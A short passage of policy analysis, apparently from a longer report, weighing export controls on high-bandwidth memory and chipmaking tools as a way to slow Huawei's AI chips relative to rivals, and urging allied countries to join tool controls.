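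For a relative aim, the order is nearly reversed. A control on HBM parts costs allied firms little and hurts Huawei most in decode, where substitutes are weakest. It loses value as CXMT's HBM improves, which Epoch AI expects between 2026 and 2028. A government with that aim would gain most by closing the gaps in the parts control soon and by persuading Japan, the Netherlands and Austria to join controls on tools while Chinese factories still depend on those tools.
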